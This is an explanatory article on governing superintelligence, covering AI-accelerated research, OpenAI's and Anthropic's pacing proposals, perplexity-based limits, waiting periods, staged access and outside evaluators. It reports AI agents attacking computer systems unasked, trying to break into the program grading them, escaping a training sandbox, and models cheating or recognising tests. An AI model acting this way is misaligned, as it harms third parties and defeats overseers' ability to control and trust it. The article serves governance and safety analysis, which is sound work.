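# Governing superintelligence: staged deployment, international bodies and the concentration of power

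## What superintelligence is and why its governance is disputed

Superintelligence, sometimes called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Governing it means deciding who may build it, how fast, who inspects it and who benefits. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a short plan in May 2023. Other developers, research groups and governments have since proposed their own, and several of these contradict one another.

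Superintelligence means AI more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as able as skilled people at all kinds of tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines AGI as AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes superintelligence as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Neither definition includes a test that an inspector could run, which is a problem for any law that takes effect when a system reaches one of these levels.

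Today's models fit badly on a single scale because their judgement lags behind their ability to carry out tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The best now succeed half the time on largely software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself*, using evidence up to May 2026, that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing which goals to pursue.

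### From training run to release

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Its models go through training, testing, internal use and release, and most governance proposals apply at one of these stages.

Developers train a neural network on a very large body of text and other data, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts the data well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems, often by rewarding successful attempts. Training uses computing power, or compute, which engineers count in operations (FLOP). MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that the compute in notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, and improvements made after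 the main training run added perhaps another threefold. A legal limit stated in FLOP therefore covers only part of the growth in capability, and on those trends a fixed limit allows a more capable model every year.

The developer's staff, sometimes with outsiders, then test what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and whether it behaves as intended. Many plans require extra safeguards or permission once a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of measured ability.

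The public sees less of developers' internal use of AI than of any other use, and a rule that applies only at release does not cover it. Developers use new models for their own coding and research, often before anyone outside has access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that these internal models are stronger than the public ones. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automatic screen checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the more than a billion actions it checked that month. People cannot do this checking by hand. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment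 is changing at Anthropic*, calculated that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce.

A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can run the model on its own machines and sell access, which it can later restrict or withdraw. Or it can publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone can download and run and that the developer cannot take back.

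### AI that builds AI

Internal use matters so much because the agents' work includes making their successors. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, but the term is used for two degrees of this. Anthropic reserved it for a system that could design and develop its own successor without human help, and added, "We are not there yet". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), used it for AI's growing part in building the next generation, and wrote that this had begun across the industry and had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The two statements are compatible, and the available measurements concern the second, partial kind.

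The fullest outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

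Lorica reports that estimates of the doubling range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure is 1.4 when models from other companies are included. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) relay the assessors' caveat that the speed-up may be confined to tasks that a computer can grade. Progress has also jumped before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows the best scores on a combined index of benchmarks rising 90% faster from April 2024, about when models trained to reason at length appeared. METR's comparison period starts at roughly that date, so the new doubling is in addition to the earlier acceleration, but the earlier episode is a reminder that a change of method can produce such a jump. Outsiders can check the attribution to AI less easily than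 the doubling itself, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling in the rate of progress would imply for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the algorithmic improvements that make each unit of compute more effective, so the growth rates of the two add up. If both had been contributing equally and compute keeps growing as before, the multipliers must grow three times as fast to double the total growth rate, since (1 + 3) is twice (1 + 1). Cotra used a range of two to three times.

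Finding multipliers in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery goes with the square root of their product:

discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If the compute available for experiments stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the effective labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. The calculation assumes that labour and compute carry equal weight, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. But if faster research makes research faster still, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

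Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research AI already leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of the company's agents and the division of compute. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), staff measured the first of these by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, which Claude models graded on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. Because Anthropic's own models graded their contribution, the steep rise is more informative than the exact level.

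OpenAI describes a similar stage in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Anthropic said the process could stop compounding if chips and energy run short, or if good research judgement cannot come from more training alone, though it thought a stall unlikely. METR's team saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is redacted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible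 that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected of future models.

### Two dangers that call for different remedies

Loss of control is the danger that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct them. Amodei points to a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program grading its work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet's infrastructure. Self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next, could also make rare cases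 of bad behaviour compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", according to an Anthropic report quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

The other danger is that people use superintelligence to take over, which could happen even if the AI works as intended. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this risk of a human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" separately from the risk of a takeover by AI. They were arguing against the view that everything depends on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. An AI that reliably obeys its owner removes the danger of lost control but does not reduce the danger that its owner will use it to take over.

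Measures that reduce the risk of losing control of AI can increase the risk of concentrated power, and vice versa. People who mainly fear loss of control will want few developers, close inspection, secret weights and slow progress, since every extra project is another place where an accident could happen. People who mainly fear concentrated power will want many parties to have access to the technology. A licence that only two companies can obtain would seem prudent to the first group and monopolistic to the second. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

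Rapid technological change makes the choice harder because it leaves little time to correct mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They expect AI to speed up technological progress in a similar way while human deliberation and institutional schedules stay much the same. On that view, rules for superintelligence have to be in place before anyone can be sure they are needed.

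### OpenAI's plan of May 2023

In an OpenAI post published on May 22, 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. They argued that the world could not wait for harm before reacting, because the risks might extend to human survival. They compared the technology to nuclear energy and synthetic biology.

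Their plan had three parts. The first was for the leading developers to coordinate, in one of two ways. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much the most capable AI improves each year, backed by a new organisation.

That organisation would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. It would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict "degrees of deployment and levels of security". Restricting degrees of deployment is an early form of staged deployment, in which a developer builds or releases AI in steps and each wider step depends on evidence from the last. Tracking compute and energy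 use would help the agency find the projects it had to inspect. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of its likely requirements, and individual countries could then put them into law. The agency would concentrate on risks to human survival and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

The remaining part was technical: somebody had to learn how to make a superintelligence safe, which the authors called an open research question.

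They also argued that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They judged the risks of the AI of 2023 to be in line with those of other internet technologies, and feared that applying the standards meant for the strongest systems to weaker ones would dilute the attention the strongest needed. The exemption can look generous because it spares small developers the cost of compliance. It can also look self-serving because the heaviest duties begin to apply to a challenger as it starts to catch up with the leaders.

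The post said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but acknowledged that its authors did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. It also did not give a number for the threshold or specify who would run the agency and what would happen to a state that refused inspection.

OpenAI expected superintelligence to bring enormous benefits and thought that stopping its development would be risky and difficult. It argued that because the cost of building superintelligence was falling each year and the number of builders was rising, a halt would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. This argument is in tension with the hope that an agency could find large projects by their use of compute and electricity. If inspectors can find projects to license them, they can also find them to enforce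 a ban, at least while such projects remain large. The argument against a ban is stronger over the long term, because falling costs let smaller and less visible groups do the work.

### Five families of proposal

Most of what followed develops some part of that post, or takes up the option it rejected.

| Family | What it would do | Where it mainly acts |
|---|---|---|
| Building in stages under agreed limits | Developers slow the growth of capability and take each larger step only on evidence from the last; OpenAI's essay of November 2026 and Amodei's call for "pacing" belong here | Training, internal use and release |
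| Standards bodies, outside evaluators and national law | Independent assessors test models and check developers' conduct, with or without legal force | Testing and internal use |
| An international agency | Inspectors apply common standards across borders | Large training projects and their release |
| A treaty of prohibition | States forbid superintelligence until they have grounds to think it safe | Training, before it starts |
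| Joint projects and shared ownership | Several states, or a broad set of investors, own or direct a single effort, and the public has a say in its use | Ownership of the developer itself |

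## Building in stages under agreed limits

The case for building superintelligence in stages starts from the claim that people can learn to control such systems only by working with ones that come close. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone effectively. Trying to learn about alignment from them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models cheat, and some have attacked computer systems that nobody asked them to attack, so researchers now have real faults to study. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning leads to a policy of pacing, which means slowing AI progress without stopping development.

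A halt would also have drawbacks. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long halt could delay other cures. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30, 2026 essay by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argues that competition between developers gives people choice and helps prevent power from concentrating.

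How persuasive this is depends on how long alignment will take. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard for an international deal, and resume development, slowly, only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Building in stages leaves time to find and fix the faults if Amodei is right about the year or two, but if Lifland is right, developers who build this way will reach superintelligence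 before they have solved alignment.

Developers can introduce stages at different points. A capability limit forbids them to train a model beyond some level until safeguards catch up. A waiting period allows the training but stops developers from using the new model to research its successor for a time. Staged access determines which outsiders may use the finished model, and how freely.

### A ceiling that rises with safeguards

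Altman and Brockman want frontier developers to share a capability limit. One of their two principles is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. The other principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

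The earliest threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had made the case for common limits eight days earlier. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, and models to get better at recognising tests. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which developers would commit to staying below a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring. One such milestone would be a successor to the widespread method of reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. The limit would therefore rise when researchers solved a particular problem, however long that took.

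To locate the limit, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and perplexity depends on the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

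Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens each time would have the same perplexity. A better model that assigned each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. It is about 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one.

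OpenAI has tracked the score since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured the score on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. The loss fell by only 0.23 between the original ChatGPT and the models that began to solve open problems, and the next expected change lies within another 0.08. An agreement would therefore have to set its limit to at least two decimal places, and inspectors would have to measure the loss just as precisely.

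Pachocki chose this score because he thinks AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, to compress) a very large amount of data. If surprising abilities come mainly from progress in that process, developers can use a measure of prediction as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. The measure works equally well whether people or AI systems did the research. Developers can also check it during pretraining, the initial stage of learning from data, before anyone uses the model. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer picture of its position by publishing its scores, a disadvantage that Pachocki thought worth accepting.

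However, Altman and Brockman did not give a figure for the limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, called the limit a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That description is fair, because developers may raise the limit whenever their own confidence grows. Pachocki's version is stricter if somebody other than the developer judges the result, because a developer can then visibly fail to reach a monitoring milestone.

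OpenAI has shown it will sometimes stop without an agreement. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, which is meant to keep agents away from outside systems. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they argue for shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a game in which everyone gains if all hold back, but anyone who holds back alone loses. OpenAI researchers were among the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that, as Fortune (2026) reported, described a world that "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately. A common measure of capability would be one such tool.

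### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss has a serious gap as the basis for a limit, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for good outputs.

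Kaplan compares loss with a combined index of benchmarks like Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. These measures can diverge widely. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which was trained to reason at length, have the same loss of about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models improve by 16.6 points a year. If Anthropic's index uses the same scale as Epoch AI's, training after pretraining added about eleven months' worth of progress without changing the loss.

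Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same gap across 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's index score from its release date and the loss of the underlying pretrained model. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall, so a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, with a margin of error from 35% to 75% of the original speed. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models. It may also be too hopeful, because developers in this period could improve both stages of training, and under a cap they would put more effort into the uncapped stage.

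Kaplan fears this and warns that heavier reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, so training that rewards high scores more intensively could encourage such attacks.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each one measures it on its own private code and splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one developer splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, the loss per token is 1.0 for the first model and 0.75 for the second, which makes the second look far more advanced. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a careless comparison would place Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by a unit that doesn't depend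 on tokens, such as the number of characters, corrects for this, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Testing every model on the same text would remove the other difference, but only while the text stayed secret, because a model that has trained on it will predict it too well.

A cap on loss also gives developers a reason to make their models predict text badly on purpose. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. Developers might find less obvious tricks that have the same effect.

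| Measure | When a developer can read it | Progress it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms at every stage |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Reinforcement learning and other later improvements |
| Index of benchmarks | After training | Abilities that the benchmarks do not cover |

Perplexity is still a better basis for limits than compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. An index of benchmarks also covers later training, but it arrives late, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the disagreement with Kaplan is mostly about which other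 measurements to add.

### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei would slow AI's improvement of AI at a later point, once a model exists. The November essay outlines a law with five elements, including audits, embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a developer) and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not apply the model to research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the pledge quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei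 outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

How much a wait slows research depends on how fast the research already goes. Say that a cycle, from one new model to the next, takes T days, and that no useful work happens during the wait. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to T + 14 days, so the speed falls to this fraction of what it was:

T / (T + 14)

If a cycle lasts 126 days, research keeps 90% of its speed. If AI has shortened the cycle to 14 days, it keeps 50%. The same arithmetic for longer waits gives these speeds:

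| Length of cycle without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 days | 90% | 68% | 58% |
| 60 days | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 14 days | 50% | 19% | 13% |

A fixed wait does little at first and more as the development cycle shortens. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. But a 14-day wait would still permit 26 generations of models a year, which leaves room for very rapid change, while a 60-day wait would permit six.

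Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that researchers would keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They added the waits to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI speeds up its own development. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, both far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but in general a wait deprives a developer only of its new model's advantage over the old one, so it matters most when each model is a large improvement on the last.

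Häggström reaches a similar conclusion through a rougher calculation, assuming for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Even if every wait lasted the full 14 days, that would add only 84 days. Häggström compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the only safe course is to stop.

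Any such rule also needs a definition of research that makes models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, drafted one for a related rule, which would cap the compute that companies spend on improving their models. They prefer a definition that leaves compute free for safety work and outside users to the simplest one, which would count everything an AI company does. They would still rather count some harmless work than miss real capabilities work, because companies would relabel their projects to escape the cap. Anthropic's 14-day pledge is open to the same problem. For example, an agent that repairs the software for running experiments helps both the safety team and the capabilities team.

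Anthropic also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei's main reasons were to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and he said that no specific security incident had prompted the decision. The delay is three times as long as the new waiting period, and it holds back the model itself. It may still set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving their methods before the January run. The episode shows that a leading company will sometimes give up time, but Anthropic chose both the length of the delay and the reasons for it, so this is weak evidence of how the company would behave under a rule it had not chosen.

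### Widening access by degrees

Staged access is the oldest of these practices. In February 2019, OpenAI published only a much smaller version of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, citing the danger that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download the weights of each version, so OpenAI could limit only the size of the model it released. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights private and sold access instead, which let it choose its customers.

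OpenAI came to treat gradual release as a way to learn. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that developers must test systems in the real world because theory alone cannot predict every problem. Each wider release shows how people misuse a model while its abilities are still modest, and gives others time to prepare. After the Hugging Face incident, Altman said that developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels", for instance by fixing software before attackers could use the same models to exploit it.

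By 2026 governments had begun to influence how AI companies staged their releases. Fortune reported that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. On November 9 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, with access based on who the user is and what they need to do. According to its announcement, anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

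This arrangement lets defenders use abilities that would be dangerous if everyone had them. It also lets the developer decide who counts as a defender, and it protects the public only until someone publishes the weights of a comparably capable model. It provides evidence mostly about misuse by customers. A year of orderly use by hospitals and security firms would be little evidence of how a much more capable successor would behave with less supervision.

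### Models that never leave the company

Staged access does not cover internal use, and some of the worst recent incidents happened before any release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and the agent that caused the September pause escaped from a training environment. A licence to sell the finished product would have come too late to prevent either incident.

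Keeping a powerful model inside the company has advantages. Criminals cannot rent it, and competitors cannot train their own models on its outputs. Fewer people handle it, and the developer can shut it down without cutting off millions of customers. These may be sufficient reasons not to release a model that has, for example, dangerous knowledge of biology.

The drawback is that an internal model can still help build the next one, which is the work that worries Amodei most. If a law made release difficult and left internal use alone, developers might put more of their computing power into research, which would speed up the loop. Outsiders would also know less about what AI can do, since independent testers often depend on public models. Westover and Sheffield exempt outside access from their cap partly because it spreads power and information about what models can do. OpenAI describes a related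 danger in its published principles, that a handful of companies could hold power by using and controlling superintelligence themselves. A company that kept its best system private would be in that position even if it never misused the system.

Stages therefore have to begin before release. A capability limit applies during training and Anthropic's wait applies to internal research, so both cover models that the public never sees. Both also depend far more on the developer's honesty than a release rule does, because outsiders cannot learn of a breach unless someone inside the company can report it.

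### Smarter than people, and beyond their understanding

Altman and Brockman's limit would apply even to AI that does what its makers want. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". To direct a system, people must be able to judge what it proposes. As the gap in ability widens, they can no longer tell a good plan from a bad one or foresee where a plan will lead. They must then take the system's advice on trust or do without it, and those who do without it may lose out to those who accept it. Decisions could pass to AI in this way without any system disobeying. On this view, people stay in control only if AI's understanding remains roughly comparable to theirs.

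One objection is that people already govern specialists they do not understand. Patients and company boards judge experts by results, ask for second opinions and dismiss those who fail. Checking work is also often easier than doing it. A short computer program can verify a mathematical proof that no person could have found. These methods work less well when the results take decades to appear or cannot be reversed, as with advice on war or the design of institutions. Second opinions also lose much of their value when the advisers are copies of one model. Amodei described the agents in the Hugging Face incident as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The case for comparable ability is therefore strong for irreversible decisions but weak for work that can be tested. This is a reason to restrict what AI may decide as well as how able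 it may become.

The phrase "smarter than people" is also hard to turn into a rule. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. If so, nobody can say that a model is twice as capable as a person, or that this year's improvement equals last year's. Enforcing a ceiling would not require equal units, since an inspector needs to know only whether a model is above or below it. But even the order of models depends on the measure. GPT-4o and o1 tie on loss but differ widely on the index. Claude's ability is also uneven, as it is better at running experiments than at choosing them. Perplexity does not help, because a loss of 0.69 on OpenAI's private code does not correspond to any level of human ability.

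The effect of a limit also depends on which people the model is compared with. A model could surpass any single expert and still fall short of a large organisation, or of an expert with good AI tools. Altman wants the limits to rise "as human capabilities grow". If those capabilities include what people can do with AI assistance, every stronger assistant would raise the limit for the next model, and the limit would never constrain development.

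Developers could avoid the comparison by testing oversight directly. They could plant faults in a model's work and see whether a particular team, with stated tools and a fixed amount of time, finds them. In November 2025, OpenAI suggested that frontier developers agree on standards for control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold even if a model tries to get around them. Such tests would give inspectors a result to check, and a team's failure would be a definite reason to stop. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does in real work, and Pachocki expects this problem to grow.

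## Standards bodies, outside evaluators and national law

A developer that builds in stages must decide at the end of each one whether the evidence is good enough to continue. By then it has spent heavily on the model, and its competitors are close behind. Many proposals would therefore give some or all of that judgement to someone else. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares the problem to requiring companies to publish their accounts in a country without auditors. Walmart would report its income, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the figure was true. Similarly, if a law requires AI companies to publish safety plans but gives nobody the job of checking compliance, outsiders can't tell whether the companies follow their plans.

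An outsider who sees only the finished model also misses dangers from internal use and from models that recognise tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, would benefit from wider access, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument.

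Supporters of outside judgement think that one leading country can start without waiting for a treaty. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argues in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States could go first because of its economic and technical standing. If American law let only tested models onto the domestic market, foreign developers who wanted customers there would have to take the test too. OpenAI says the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match.

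A market rule is weaker against a model that people can download from a foreign website or one that a foreign company uses only for its own research. Other countries may also distrust the body that sets the standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards.

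### Four designs for an outside judge

Hassabis proposes an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a nonprofit funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). The AI body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether its weights were open or closed. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

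Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test their abilities in hacking and biology and look for signs of deception. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train for them. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

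Industry would supply most of the money, because good testers and large-scale tests are expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the sellers of the bonds they rated and whose failures damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Hassabis's safeguard is a board with an independent majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). FINRA has a similar rule, but the Council notes a persistent worry that public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull a board away from the public's priorities. The Council would keep industry money out of standards writing and spend it on shared testing equipment instead. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading company's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a danger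 FINRA never faced.

FINRA has power over brokers because the law requires those who deal with the public to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. Hassabis's proposed body would have no such power in its voluntary phase, when a developer that refused a test would lose only some prestige. The plan also gives no date or measurable condition for making testing compulsory, so developers would have a reason to argue that the tests were not ready.

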